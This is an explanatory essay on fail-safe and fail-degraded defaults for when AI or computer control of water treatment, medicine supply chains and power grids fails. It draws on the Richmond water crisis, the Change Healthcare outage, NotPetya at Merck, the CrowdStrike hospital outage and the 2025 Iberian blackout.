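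The speed of a dosing pump should always follow the flow of water, even after the AI that sets the dose fails. Suppose an AI raises the dose to 3 mg/L during a storm and then fails. If the pump holds its speed while the flow drops to a quarter, the dose becomes 12 mg/L. If the flow stops and the pump keeps running, the chemical collects in one stretch of pipe and reaches customers as a concentrated slug when the works restarts. After a failure, the works should hold the last dose per litre only briefly, then return to a preset value that the operators review each season.

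Three months after the flood, Richmond's plant overdosed the water with fluoride for five hours while workers were installing a new fluoride pump. City of Richmond's *Installation of new pump led to increased fluoridation levels* (2025) gave a reading of 2.67 mg/L, below the legal limit of 4.0. According to The Richmonder's *Water regulators say Richmond's system wasn't set up to get accurate fluoride*, the state regulator later pointed to a sample from a neighbouring county that showed at least 3.86 mg/L, and noted that nobody had taken samples during the overdose. The fluoride system had been off for repairs beforehand. A town can do without fluoride for weeks, so there is no good reason to keep dosing when control is in doubt.

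Chlorine is different, because a works that stops adding it while water still flows repeats the failure at Walkerton. The interlock has to stop the chlorine when the water stops, and stop the supply to the town when the chlorine stops. At Richmond, gravity kept the water moving, so stopping it required closing a valve as well as switching off the pumps.

The valve needs its own source of energy, such as a spring or a battery that staff test. SEH recommends testing every six months. It would also like Richmond to raise the pump motors to ground level, so that they survive an overflow without any person or device having to act. Modern standards require clearwells to have an overflow pipe, which would carry the water away harmlessly, but the old plant was exempt and has little room for one. These passive measures cost more than batteries, but they remove a combination of faults instead of relying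 on another device to handle it.

A pump with no safe default made Richmond's recovery harder. One remote pumping station was not connected to the control system and apparently had no adequate automatic cut-off. It kept running after the plant had stopped and emptied the tanks where chlorine disinfects the water. Another station then had no water to pump, so the pressure fell in a pipe that powered some valves in one half of the plant. Staff had been trying to restart that half first and had to switch to the other. SEH estimates the delay at an hour or two.

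### No water or doubtful water

A town without running water can't flush its toilets or rely on its fire hydrants. Hospitals also need water for cleaning, cooling and dialysis. During the Richmond crisis, state agencies helped arrange tanker trucks for healthcare sites, according to the Virginia Department of Health. Tankers can supply a few hospitals, but they can't supply a whole city's hydrants.

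Supplying water that may contain germs, with a warning, is usually better than supplying none. People can still use it to wash clothes, flush toilets and fight fires, and they can make it safe to drink by boiling it. Shutting down the works also does not avoid the need for a warning, because dirty water can get in through leaks when the pressure in the pipes falls too low. Virginia requires at least 20 pounds per square inch at every connection for this kind of reason, and Richmond's pressure fell below that. The boil notice there began on the afternoon of 6 January and lasted until 11 January, so residents who had been short of water still had to boil it for about two days after the pressure recovered.

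Supplying doubtful water without a warning is far worse, as Walkerton showed. When the warning came, local AM and FM stations broadcast it, but television did not, nobody delivered leaflets, and some residents did not hear about it that day. Boiling does not remove excess fluoride, and it slightly increases the concentration as water evaporates. If a chemical may be the problem, the treatment plant should stop dosing at once and keep the affected water out of the town if it can.

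A works with full storage doesn't have to choose straight away. Suppose the town with 20 million litres sets aside 5 million for fires and pressure, leaving 15 million, which will last nine hours. If the disinfection becomes doubtful, the works can stop while the town uses water it has already treated. If warning everyone takes three hours and restarting takes two, and staff can do both at once, they have six hours to find the fault before they must prepare to send out doubtful water under a boil notice.

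The timing depends on demand. On a hot day when the town uses 60 million litres, the nine hours become six, and staff have only three hours to investigate. A fixed timer can't account for this, so the controller should calculate the deadline from current demand and the tank level, and it must exclude any tank that is empty for repairs.

### What AI controls in water plants

AI in water treatment has so far mostly chosen setpoints and given advice. Researchers in Alberta, Canada, began one line of work using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the best results. *GVFs in the Real World* (2023) describes a system that predicted sensor readings at a working drinking-water plant but did not control it. *ISL Adapt*, from the Alberta AI research institute Amii, describes experiments at a smaller pilot plant.

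The company RL Core (also written RLCore) now sells a controller based on this approach. The Logic's *The very boring ways AI is actually changing the world* reported its use in Drayton Valley, an Alberta town of about 8,000 people. According to RL Core's own account, *Drayton Valley Coagulant Dosing Agent*, the AI there adjusts the target coagulant dose within limits that the operators manage. The task is useful but limited, and other equipment handles disinfection.

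Alberta Municipalities' *AI Optimizes Drayton Valley's Water Operations* reports 13% less chemical use and 15% less water wasted in cleaning the filters. The vendor, RL Core, also claims the 13% saving on its website, but it attributes a 14.6% reduction in cleaning water to EPCOR, a different utility, so it is unclear which utility achieved the 15% reduction. Neither figure measures how water quality compared with that in a period of ordinary control under similar river conditions.

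In 2026 RLCore launched RLTune, a product for dosing, pumping and aeration (blowing air into wastewater). It learns from a year or two of a plant's records and then adjusts the process continuously, running on top of the existing control system, according to WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization*. Martha White, a co-founder, told the magazine that operators don't have time to change a dosing rate every five minutes. Ganesh Rao, the chief executive, said that one new customer could save 15% or 20% of its power bill. The estimate came from a simulation, and Rao expected real data within two months.

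Rao also said that operators stay in control because they have information that the AI lacks, such as when a football game will raise demand. WaterWorld's article does not explain what happens to the dose when an operator switches the AI off. Since RLTune leaves the old control system in place, the local controller probably keeps the last setpoint until someone changes it. This is the Simplex arrangement from the earlier section on learned controllers, but without any published evidence that the fallback is adequate.

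A stale coagulant dose should do fairly little harm at Drayton Valley, because the plant uses ultrafiltration, which pushes water through membranes fine enough to block bacteria. If the dose is too low after a storm, the membranes will clog faster and the staff will see the pressure change. *GVFs in the Real World* notes that a dosing change affects filter pressure within 30 minutes, while too much chemical can degrade the filter over months. A plant with sand filters, such as Richmond's, depends more on the coagulant to remove germs, so the same stale dose would do more harm.

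Other engineers want to give AI more to do. In *Agentic AI In The Water Sector* (2026), Dhanasekar and Moskovitz describe AI agents that would predict the load on a treatment plant and send new setpoints directly to its local controllers. They recommend that a person approve each action at first. Later, a utility might let the agent change a chemical dose by up to 10% without approval.

The local controller should measure that 10% limit from a baseline that only the operators can change. If the limit applied to each change separately, eight increases in a row would more than double the dose, and an AI that acts every five minutes could make them in 40 minutes. Dhanasekar and Moskovitz also warn that two agents with different goals, such as saving energy and maintaining pressure, could keep overriding each other. Switching off only one agent could then leave the plant at an extreme setting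 which that agent had been counteracting.

### The default the evidence supports

The two cases support a fail-degraded default for the service as a whole. When the AI stops, local controllers should keep treating and supplying water at preset values, even if that uses more chemicals and electricity. Individual parts should stop when continuing would be dangerous, and the town should use stored water in the meantime. Once storage runs low, supplying water that may be unsafe, with a prompt warning, is usually better than supplying no water.

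Walkerton is an obvious reason to doubt this. Its contaminated water killed seven people, and a rule that favours keeping the water on could lead to similar deaths. O'Connor's remedy was to shut the well, but he assumed that the town could use its other wells, so the service would still be fail-degraded. A village with one well and a small tank could shut the well for a few hours, but after that it would need tankers or a boil notice. It should arrange both before it lets an AI run the dosing.

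The default also relies on the local sensors, which may be wrong. Richmond's operators reported that their meters for incoming river water had been inaccurate for years and could differ from other measurements by up to 50%. Because of this, they set some chemical doses by hand. An AI might learn to compensate for a bad meter, and removing the AI would then expose a fault that everyone had stopped noticing. A utility should repair its meters before it installs the AI, and check them against hand measurements afterwards.

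Some managers may prefer skilled staff as the fallback. Virginia already requires that pumps and chemical feeders under automatic control can also be run by hand. A later section covers official guidance on AI in industrial control, which addresses the question more broadly. Hand control is a reasonable last resort when there are hours to spare, but Richmond's experience is a reason not to rely on it. The plant ran largely by hand, with three operators on the night shift, and staff could not keep up with the water even though they followed their instructions. The state's investigators recommended more automation.

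A conventional automatic fallback will sit unused for most of the year, and Richmond's batteries sat unused too. The switch-off drills suggested earlier for low tanks should therefore include whole days on the old controllers, some of them when the river is dirty. A utility that is unwilling to run such a drill with staff standing by and full tanks should not expect the fallback to work at 5:45 on a winter morning. The utility will lose some of its savings on drill days.

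## Medicine supply: the Change Healthcare shutdown

A town's stored water lasts for hours, but most medicines keep for months or years, so a medicine supply chain can survive a much longer loss of control if it holds enough stock. In February 2024, however, pharmacies across the United States struggled to fill prescriptions for medicines they had on their shelves, because the computer network they used to check whether a patient's insurer would pay had gone down after a cyberattack. The network belonged to Change Healthcare, a subsidiary of the insurance group UnitedHealth. No AI was involved, but pharmacies would be in much the same position if a provider withdrew an AI from thousands of them on the same morning.

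### A protective stop

Change Healthcare passes claims, payments and approvals between insurers and healthcare providers. It handled 15 billion transactions a year and touched one in three American patient records, according to the American Hospital Association's *Change Healthcare Cyberattack Having Significant Disruptions on Patient Care, Hospitals’ Finances* (2024). It served about 900,000 doctors, 33,000 pharmacies and 5,500 hospitals, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Senators blast UnitedHealth CEO for lackluster cybersecurity, monopoly* (2024).

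In *Testimony of Andrew Witty* (2024), UnitedHealth's chief executive told a Senate committee how the attack unfolded. On 12 February, criminals used compromised login details to enter a remote-access portal that did not require a second proof of identity. They moved through Change's systems and copied data. On 21 February they launched ransomware that encrypted the systems, making them unusable. UnitedHealth did not yet know how the attackers had got in, so it immediately cut the connections to Change's data centres.

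Witty called the disconnection extremely disruptive but right, and said no evidence had emerged that the malware spread beyond Change. He was defending his own company, but the decision looks sound under the stop-or-continue rule. The disconnection came nine days too late to protect the data, but it may have kept hospitals and insurers from being infected, and the encrypted systems could not process many claims anyway.

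Change was fail-safe if we consider only the danger to connected networks. Most of the harm from stopping fell on pharmacies, hospitals and patients, who had no say in the decision. Restarting took much longer than stopping because the company rebuilt the network from scratch instead of trusting the old one. By 7 March, 15 days after the disconnection, 99% of the pharmacies that had used Change could process claims again. On 1 May, ten weeks after the disconnection, payments through Change were still at about 86% of their earlier level.

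If refill dates are evenly spread, a 15-day outage leaves half of patients needing a refill when they collect 30 days of medicine at a time, compared with one in six when they collect 90 days. The medicine in patients' homes is therefore part of the chain's grace period, and longer prescriptions are an easy way to extend it for people whose treatment rarely changes.

### Paper claims and emergency loans

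An American pharmacist normally sends a claim while filling the prescription, and the insurer's computer replies within seconds with the amount the patient owes. Without that reply, the pharmacist can charge the full price, send the patient away, or hand over the medicine and hope the insurer pays later. During the outage, pharmacists had to submit claims by hand. UnitedHealth redirected claims to Change's competitors, which helped claims processing recover faster than Change itself did.

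The American Hospital Association surveyed nearly 1,000 hospitals between 9 and 12 March, when most pharmacies were already back, and 74% still reported direct effects on patient care. Nearly 40% said that patients had difficulty getting care because of delays in insurers' procedures, such as approving a treatment in advance. Of the 82% with cash-flow problems, nearly 60% reported an effect on revenue of $1 million a day or more.

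Most hospitals had workarounds, but 81% found them only somewhat successful and another 11% found them unsuccessful. Two thirds said it was difficult or very difficult to switch to another clearinghouse, a company that routes claims. The association lobbies for hospitals, and hospitals in serious trouble had more reason to answer its survey, so the true shares of hospitals with these problems may be lower.

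As a fallback, UnitedHealth had advanced more than $6.5 billion in early payments and interest-free loans by 26 April. Witty admitted that some early estimates of providers' needs were too low because the company could not see their claims data, which came from the system that had failed.

The damage to each hospital depended on its cash reserves, its alternative vendors and how heavily it relied on Change, according to the American Hospital Association's *Change Healthcare Cyberattack Underscores Urgent Need to Strengthen Cyber Preparedness*. Cash reserves, like stored water, can keep a hospital running for a limited time after its income falls. If a hospital normally takes in and spends 2 million dollars a day, a reserve of 60 million would cover the loss of half its income for 60 days.

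### Quarantine the batch, keep the pharmacy open

The steps that bring a medicine to a patient need different defaults for when a system fails. At the factory, a qualified person reviews each batch's production records and test results before releasing it for sale. If the system that keeps those records fails, or its data look wrong, the batch should go into quarantine. Patients cannot make a doubtful vaccine safe themselves, as they can with doubtful water by boiling it. A bad batch may reach thousands of people before anyone notices, and a recall cannot retrieve doses already taken. Quarantining a good batch harms nobody until the stock further down the supply chain runs out.

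At the pharmacy counter, by contrast, stopping supply is riskier than continuing on paper. The medicine has already passed its checks, and a pharmacist working from paper will usually hand over the right box. A patient who misses several days of insulin or epilepsy medicine can end up in hospital.

| Step | Default when control is lost or in doubt |
|---|---|
| Production | Start no new batches, but keep refrigeration and clean-room air running |
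| Batch release | Quarantine until a person can verify the records |
| Ordering | Repeat a standing order based on recent use |
| Distribution | Ship stock that has already passed release, from printed lists |
| Dispensing | Supply from stock on paper, with the pharmacist's usual checks |
| Insurers' approval and payment | Approve provisionally and settle later |

No single default is safe for the whole supply chain. Stopping everything would leave patients without safe medicine that was close at hand, but continuing everything would let factories ship unchecked batches, which is the mistake Walkerton made with Well 5. Even inside the factory, stopping everything is dangerous, because turning off the refrigeration in a vaccine store can ruin months of supply.

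Provisional approval is the hardest of these defaults to arrange because somebody has to accept the loss when a claim turns out to be invalid. Insurers can agree to do so in advance at fairly low cost, but such an agreement is hard to negotiate with thousands of pharmacies on the morning of an outage.

### Thirty days of stock

While a factory quarantines its output, pharmacies live on stock, so the quarantine can last only as long as the stock does. Suppose that the chain holds enough of a medicine for 30 days and the factory's supply takes 45 days to recover. The gap is

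$$45 - 30 = 15 \text{ days}.$$

The 45 days must include the time between the machines restarting and medicine reaching the pharmacies. If making a batch takes ten days, testing it seven and shipping it three, that time is 20 days, so the factory in this example restarted on day 25. To avoid a gap in supply, it would have had to restart by day 10.

Partial supply helps a great deal, as it does with a water tank. If a second manufacturer can meet a third of the demand, the stock lasts

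$$\frac{30}{1 - \tfrac{1}{3}} = 45 \text{ days},$$

and the gap disappears. An average can also hide a shortage. If half the pharmacies hold 10 days of stock and the other half hold 50, the first patients go without on day 11 unless someone moves medicine between them.

Just-in-time ordering, in which each delivery arrives shortly before the buyer needs it, reduces storage costs and waste but shortens the grace period. With 5 days of stock instead of 30, the same 45-day recovery leaves a gap of 40 days.

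An AI that forecasts demand well will tend to push stock down further. Buyers commonly set their safety stock, the reserve against unexpected demand, with the formula

$$\text{safety stock} = z\,\sigma\sqrt{L},$$

where $L$ is the delivery time in days, $\sigma$ is the typical error in a daily forecast and $z$ reflects how much risk of running short the buyer accepts. Take a hospital that uses about 100 vials a day and waits four days for a delivery. Its staff's forecasts are typically wrong by 30 vials a day. To run short in only 1% of order cycles, it needs a $z$ of 2.33 and therefore about 140 vials in reserve. If an AI halves the forecast error, the reserve falls to 70 vials, less than a day's use.

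If the hospital then loses the AI, its staff go back to forecasts that are wrong by 30 vials a day, but the reserve is still sized for the AI's smaller errors. The chance of running short before the next delivery rises from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 8, assuming that daily errors are independent and follow a bell curve. The formula also assumes that every delivery arrives on time, so it leaves out the risk that a factory stops production.

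A hospital could avoid this by keeping as much stock as its staff would need without the AI, plus extra of the medicines that patients can't miss. This costs more, because stock ties up money and some of it expires. A few medicines can't be stockpiled at all. Some radioactive drugs for medical scans decay within hours, so a hospital that uses them needs a second producer instead.

### Merck and the vaccine stockpile

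On 27 June 2017, the NotPetya malware disrupted manufacturing, research and sales at the American drug company Merck. The company kept shipping products throughout, according to its annual report to investors, the *2017 Form 10-K*. But it could not fill orders for some products in some markets, and lost about $260 million in sales that year as a result. Production losses and repairs cost another $285 million after insurance payments. Merck expected a backlog of orders to reduce its 2018 sales by another $200 million.

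Merck's outside manufacturers kept working, but its own production stopped for a time while demand for Gardasil 9 was higher than planned. Gardasil 9 is a vaccine against the human papillomavirus, which can cause cancer. To meet the demand, Merck borrowed doses from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) stockpile of children's vaccines.

Merck (2017) reported that the borrowing reduced its third-quarter sales by about 240 million dollars. The company returned doses worth about 115 million dollars in the fourth quarter and planned to return the rest in the second half of 2018. The stockpile worked as a fallback, but it was below its intended level for about a year, so fewer doses would have been available in a second emergency.

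The case is good evidence that holding stock works as a fallback, with two reservations. Merck attributed the borrowing partly to high demand, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the attack. The CDC stockpile also covered only certain vaccines, and Merck's other products had no comparable public reserve, though Merck's accounts don't show how many of the unfilled orders left a patient without treatment.

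### Hospitals in the CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows machines around the world. Computers that installed it crashed, and many stayed down until a technician fixed them in person. Many hospitals lost computers they used to look up and record patients' treatment.

In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) measured the outage's effects from outside the hospitals. They were already monitoring hospitals' internet connections to detect ransomware attacks. Every three hours they scanned the public internet addresses of hospitals running Epic, a widely used patient records system. Every two and a half hours they tested the connections through which other software reaches those records. They compared the results during the outage with those from the two weeks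 before it and the two weeks after.

Of 2,232 hospitals with data, 759 (34%) had disruptions that coincided with the update. The researchers identified 1,098 affected services and sorted them by hand, classing 239 as patient-facing, including systems for viewing scans, monitoring unborn babies and reading patient records. More than half of the 1,098 were irrelevant to care or impossible to identify. The median outage for record connections was about five hours.

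The study published in *JAMA Network Open* counted unresponsive services and did not measure injuries to patients. An unresponsive internet address is strong evidence that staff could not use a system, but nobody at the hospitals confirmed this, and some may have had an internal workaround. The scans also had trouble detecting services in the cloud or behind firewalls, so hospitals with simpler networks may be overrepresented. The results provide little evidence about hospitals that use other record systems.

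In *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, Dennis, Evans and colleagues (2025) describe the outage at ECU Health, the nine-hospital system in North Carolina where they work. There were 8,647 crashes among about 14,500 devices. Most recovered after a reboot, but 729 needed hands-on repair.

In the preceding months, ECU Health had given its clinical staff mobile phones. The update did not affect many of these phones, so nurses could keep giving medicines with the usual electronic records even when a workstation was down. ECU Health had not bought the phones as a backup, but they worked as one because they did not share the workstations' fault.

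The patient record system also kept running, partly by luck. The update arrived just after midnight, when few people were logged in, so many of the servers that deliver the records were not in use. Staff reported the first crashes at 1:30 am, but the executive on call did not hear of them until 3:40. An AI that stopped at the start of the morning shift would leave staff much less time to respond.

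At Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts, 45,000 computers crashed and staff switched to paper, according to Healthcare Brew's *Checking in on Mass General Brigham two years after the CrowdStrike outage*. They then had to update the electronic records. Paper keeps a hospital open, but nurses get no automatic warning about an allergy or a dangerous combination of drugs. Tully and colleagues note that hospitals often prepare poorly for such downtime, which is associated with more medical errors. Dispensing on paper is therefore fail-degraded, and it becomes harder to justify the longer the outage lasts.

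### Insulin pumps that return to a preset rate

An automated insulin pump has a well-chosen default for when it loses sensor data. Normally, a sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, and an algorithm raises or lowers the flow of insulin. If the data stop arriving, a typical pump alerts the user and, after a short wait, returns to a background rate that the user and a clinician programmed in advance. The user then checks glucose by finger-prick and makes any corrections by hand. The pump is fail-degraded because it still delivers insulin, but with less precise control.

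When the sensor fails, the preset rate is a better fallback than holding the last rate or stopping. Suppose a person's preset background rate is 1 unit an hour. After a large dinner the algorithm raises it to 2 units, and then the sensor fails for the eight hours of the night. Holding the last rate would deliver 16 units instead of 8, which could cause dangerously low blood sugar. Stopping, the only fallback in the simulated pump described earlier, would deliver none, which is also dangerous. The preset rate would deliver 8 units, which may not be ideal after a large dinner but is unlikely to be far wrong.

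Like a watchdog, this default responds only to missing data, not to believable but false readings. The preset rate can also go out of date. A person whose algorithm has worked well for two years may not have checked the rate in that time, while their weight and insulin needs have changed.

A pharmacy's standing order is equivalent to that background rate. It should be based on a recent month of ordinary use rather than the AI's last order, and somebody should review it on a fixed date.

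### AI in medicine factories

AI in the supply chain mostly predicts, classifies and recommends. Wholesalers and hospitals use it to forecast demand and propose orders. European Pharmaceutical Review reported a survey of planned investments in which 65% of respondents named predictive maintenance, which estimates when a machine will break down, and 61% named machine learning.

Sachin Bhandari, a consultant, describes a more sensitive use in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. A European drug company had an AI that read reports of production problems and proposed a risk rating, which the quality team then approved. At one site it never rated a problem above medium. The AI was trained on data from a factory that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. It gave a low or medium rating when it didn't find words such as "sterile",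 although some of the problems should have been rated high.

Human approval was supposed to be the safeguard, but each rating looked reasonable to the people who approved it. Reviewers noticed the error only when they compared several months of ratings by site. A safer default for such a tool is to treat every problem at an unfamiliar site as high risk until a person has investigated it. That would delay some good batches, which is tolerable as long as there is stock.

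The European Union and PIC/S, an international group of medicine inspectorates, have jointly published draft rules for such systems. The draft, *Annex 22*, covers AI that directly affects patient safety, product quality or data integrity. In these critical uses it allows only static models, which do not learn while in use, and requires that they always give the same output for the same input. This excludes generative AI and large language models. The draft also suggests considering an "undecided" result when a model's confidence is very low, which would work as a protective stop for that one item.

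Draft Annex 22 has no rule for what a factory should do if it loses the model altogether. It supplements Annex 11, the EU's older guidance on computerised systems, under which factories should have a tested manual or alternative system in case of a breakdown. Annex 22 still affects how long a recovery takes, because a factory whose supplier withdraws a model must first test any replacement against criteria it has set in advance. A frozen model on the factory's own computers is also much harder for a supplier to withdraw than one in the supplier's cloud, so the ban on large language models gives some protection against withdrawal, though the draft does not mention this.

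That ban may not last. The 2025 consultation drew about 1,300 comments. On 30 June and 1 July 2026, the European Medicines Agency (EMA), the EU regulator, held a workshop on whether safeguards could make generative AI acceptable in critical uses. The questions in EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* included what should happen when the safeguards fail and what risks arise when they run outside the manufacturer's control. Annex 22 was still a draft in early November. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a meeting two weeks before the workshop, gave early 2027 as its planned publication date.

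One clause of the draft could help with the fallback because it requires the AI to perform at least as well as the process it replaces. The factory therefore has to measure how well people did the job before it reassigns them. Suppose an AI camera inspects vials for cracks, and 20 trained people could do the same work at the same speed. If the factory keeps four of them practised at inspection, it can produce a fifth of its normal output without the camera, and 30 days of stock will last 37.5 days. Keeping seven would make the stock last 46 days, just enough to cover the 45-day recovery.

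## Power grids: the Iberian blackout of 2025

A medicine supply chain with a month of stock gives a factory weeks to recover from a failure. A power grid stores very little of the electricity it delivers, so generation has to match demand every second, and voltage has to stay within limits in every region. On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal went from seemingly normal operation to a total blackout in about 90 seconds. Relays, which disconnect equipment when they measure dangerous conditions, cut off power plants to protect them from high voltage. Each disconnection raised the voltage at the plants still running. AI had no known part in the collapse, but if an AI running a grid fails, the grid will depend on the same relays and automatic controls.

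### Why losing a power plant can raise the voltage

Alternating current carries two kinds of power. Active power runs motors and heaters. Reactive power moves back and forth between the electric and magnetic fields of lines and machines and does no net work, but a local surplus raises the voltage and a shortage lowers it. Bialek (2026) explains in *Iberian blackout* that a transmission line both produces and absorbs reactive power. It produces a nearly constant amount, but the amount it absorbs is proportional to the square of the current. Suppose a line produces 100 units and, when heavily loaded, absorbs 120. If the current halves, the line absorbs only 30, so it goes from removing a net 20 units from the area to adding a net 70.

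Large conventional plants can absorb or produce reactive power as needed to steady the voltage. In Spain, wind and solar plants instead absorbed it in a fixed proportion to their output, an arrangement called fixed power factor. A solar farm that halved its output also halved its absorption, even if the voltage was already too high. If a relay disconnected the farm, the voltage rose both because the absorption stopped and because the lines that had carried the farm's power became more lightly loaded.

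Only ten conventional plants were providing fast voltage control in Spain that day, according to Bialek, and few of them were in the south, where much of the solar power was. Voltage has to be controlled locally, so plants elsewhere could do little about it in the south.

### Ninety seconds on 28 April

An expert panel investigated the blackout for ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission system operators. In October 2025, ENTSO-E published the panel's account of the events (ENTSO-E, 2025). The final report on the causes, *28 April 2025 Blackout* (ENTSO-E, 2026), followed in March 2026. The report attributes the collapse to many interacting factors and calls it the first of its kind.

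In the half hour before the collapse, power swung back and forth across the network in two episodes. Bialek blames the first on faulty controls at a solar plant. Operators damped the swings by reconnecting ten high-voltage lines and cutting exports to France, but this spread less current over more lines, so the voltage rose. At 12:32 the voltage on Spain's main 400-kilovolt (kV) network was still below 420 kV, under the national limit of 435 kV.

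| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW, and smaller wind and solar units lost another 208 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A relay tripped a transformer near Granada, cutting off 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnected, a loss of 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnected, a loss of 928 MW |
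| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and automatic load shedding started |
| 12:33:20 to 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to Morocco and France disconnected |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France, a direct-current line, stopped |

The times and quantities come from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), Modern Power Systems and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. Spain lost all 25,638 MW of its load and Portugal all 5,900 MW, according to Digital Substation. Crews had restored the transmission network by shortly after midnight in Portugal and about 4 am in Spain, using power from neighbouring countries and from plants that can start without outside power.

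ESIG's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025) records that the 400 kV network was at 417.9 kV when the first large trip happened. That was within limits, but the relay was measuring voltage on the other side of the transformer, where it was too high for the relay's setting. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, argue that conventional security checks miss this danger because they look at the transmission voltage, not the voltage at each relay. The plants behind the Granada transformer had been absorbing 165 megavars of reactive power. In the previous minute, the 500 MW cut in renewable output had already removed about 100 megavars of absorption.

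Operators had equipment that could have lowered the voltage. Shunt reactors are large coils that absorb reactive power. About 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected at 12:32, but staff switched the reactors by hand and had disconnected some minutes earlier, when the swings pulled the voltage down. Albustami and Taha cite the panel's conclusion that manual control was too slow for the last 38 seconds.

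The voltages Spain permitted in normal operation were also very close to the levels at which relays could disconnect plants. Spain allowed its network to run at up to 435 kV, while plants only had to stay connected up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. Most of Europe limits normal operation to 420 kV. Some relays were set to trip below the required voltage or tripped without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass. Digital Substation reports that at least ten trips broke the rules.

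Load shedding is an emergency measure against a shortage of generation. It disconnects blocks of customers when the frequency falls too low. In Spain and Portugal it worked as designed, but the panel found that it could not stop the collapse. Bialek explains that it also made the overvoltage worse, because the disconnected customers had been absorbing reactive power and without them the lines were more lightly loaded. The automatic response was suited to a different emergency, as it was with the condenser valves at Fukushima.

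Investigators still disagree about how much each party contributed. The panel found that several conventional generators had supplied less voltage support than the rules required. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) questions whether the panel's benchmark allowed for the technical limits of nuclear plants, and puts more weight on Spain's overall system of voltage control. That emphasis should be treated with some caution, because the review was sponsored by Iberdrola and Endesa, two companies that own Spanish power plants. In April 2026, Spain's regulator began investigating both the grid operator and power companies. Maturana and Blackburn (2026) report that politicians argued about whether renewable energy was to blame. The evidence points to how Spain controlled its wind and solar plants. Portugal required such plants to help control the voltage, and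 none of its plants tripped until the Spanish cascade was well under way.

### Safe for the plant, unsafe for the grid

A solar farm that disconnects during an overvoltage is fail-safe because its equipment survives, nobody is hurt, and it can restart later. The owner therefore has good reason to set the relay cautiously. But the harm to the grid from each additional disconnection depends on how many others happen at the same time, as with the stalled taxis in San Francisco.

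A simple model shows where the danger begins. Suppose that each megawatt that trips raises the voltage enough to trip another $k$ megawatts before anything brings the voltage down. An initial loss of $L_0$ then grows to

$$L = L_0(1 + k + k^2 + \dots) = \frac{L_0}{1-k} \quad \text{if } k < 1.$$

With $k = 0.5$, the 355 MW lost near Granada would have grown to a total of 710 MW, which a large grid can easily survive. With $k = 0.9$, it would have grown to 3,550 MW. If $k$ is 1 or more, the losses continue until everything that can trip has tripped. The three batches of losses in Spain grew from 355 to 727 to 928 MW, but $k$ can't be calculated from them because the causes of many trips remain unknown. No relay can measure $k$ either, because it depends on the settings of all the other relays and on how much fast voltage control is available that day.

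Protection engineers have names for the two qualities they want from a relay. Dependability means that it trips when it should. Security means that it doesn't trip when it shouldn't. Improving one usually costs some of the other. Take two independent relays, each of which misses 1% of real faults and trips needlessly in 1% of harmless disturbances:

| Arrangement | Real faults missed | Needless trips |
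|---|---|---|
| One relay | 1% | 1% |
| Either relay can trip the plant | 0.01% | about 2% |
| Both relays must agree | about 2% | 0.01% |

Favouring dependability made sense for a long time because a missed fault can destroy a transformer or electrocute somebody, whereas the rest of the grid could cover the loss of one plant. That reasoning assumes that needless trips happen one at a time. If a hundred 30 MW solar farms each have an independent 2% chance of tripping needlessly in a disturbance, the grid loses 60 MW on average. If all hundred have the same setting and measure the same disturbance, the grid can lose 3,000 MW at once in a common-cause failure, even though all the components work as their owners specified.

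### The Blue Cut fire

On 16 August 2016, a wildfire in southern California caused a short circuit on a 500 kV line. Protective equipment cleared it in about four hundredths of a second, as it should. But solar plants across the region then stopped supplying a total of 1,178 MW, although none had lost its connection to the grid.

NERC's *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017) attributes about 700 MW of the lost output to inverters miscalculating the grid's frequency. NERC writes North America's grid reliability standards. The short circuit briefly distorted the voltage wave, and many inverters calculated from it that the frequency had dropped to 57 hertz (Hz) or lower, where they were set to trip within 10 milliseconds. The real frequency never went below 59.867 Hz, on a grid that runs at 60.

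The grid lost about another 450 MW when inverters paused because the voltage had fallen below 90% of normal. They stayed connected but supplied no current, and took about two minutes to return to full output. The fault that triggered the pause lasted less than a twentieth of a second.

The settings came partly from a misreading of a NERC standard. The standard had a curve showing how far frequency could stray before a plant was allowed to disconnect, but many manufacturers believed that a plant had to disconnect immediately beyond the curve. NERC recommended clarifying that plants beyond the curve may trip if needed to protect their equipment, and adding a delay so that a distorted wave could pass. NERC's *Inverter-Based Resource Disturbance Analysis* (2018) lists 26 solar developments and ten inverter manufacturers in the event, so buying from different suppliers had not protected the grid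 from a shared misreading.

The frequency recovered in about seven minutes and there was no blackout. But the grid's operators found ten more events of this type by May 2017. In Utah in 2023, nine solar plants also failed to keep running through an ordinary fault, and the grid lost 921 MW, NERC reported.

### From "disconnect" to "stay connected"

Ride-through is a plant's ability to stay connected and keep operating during a disturbance. Early rules for small generators did not require it. *Revision of IEEE Standard 1547* (Walling, 2017) describes the 2003 version of the main North American standard, which specified only when generators had to disconnect. If the voltage fell to 85% of normal, a generator had to disconnect within two seconds, but it could do so in a sixtieth of a second.

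This had a sound safety reason. When a breaker isolates a damaged local line, solar panels on that line can keep it live, which endangers repair crews and the public. Small generators were also so few in 2003 that losing them would hardly have affected the grid.

A 2014 amendment to the standard allowed generators to ride through disturbances (NRECA, 2018), and the 2018 revision required them to. For each size of disturbance, the standard now sets a time before which a generator must not trip and a later time by which it must (Narang, 2018, *TUT-04 Introduction*). A generator must still disconnect if the fault is on its own circuit.

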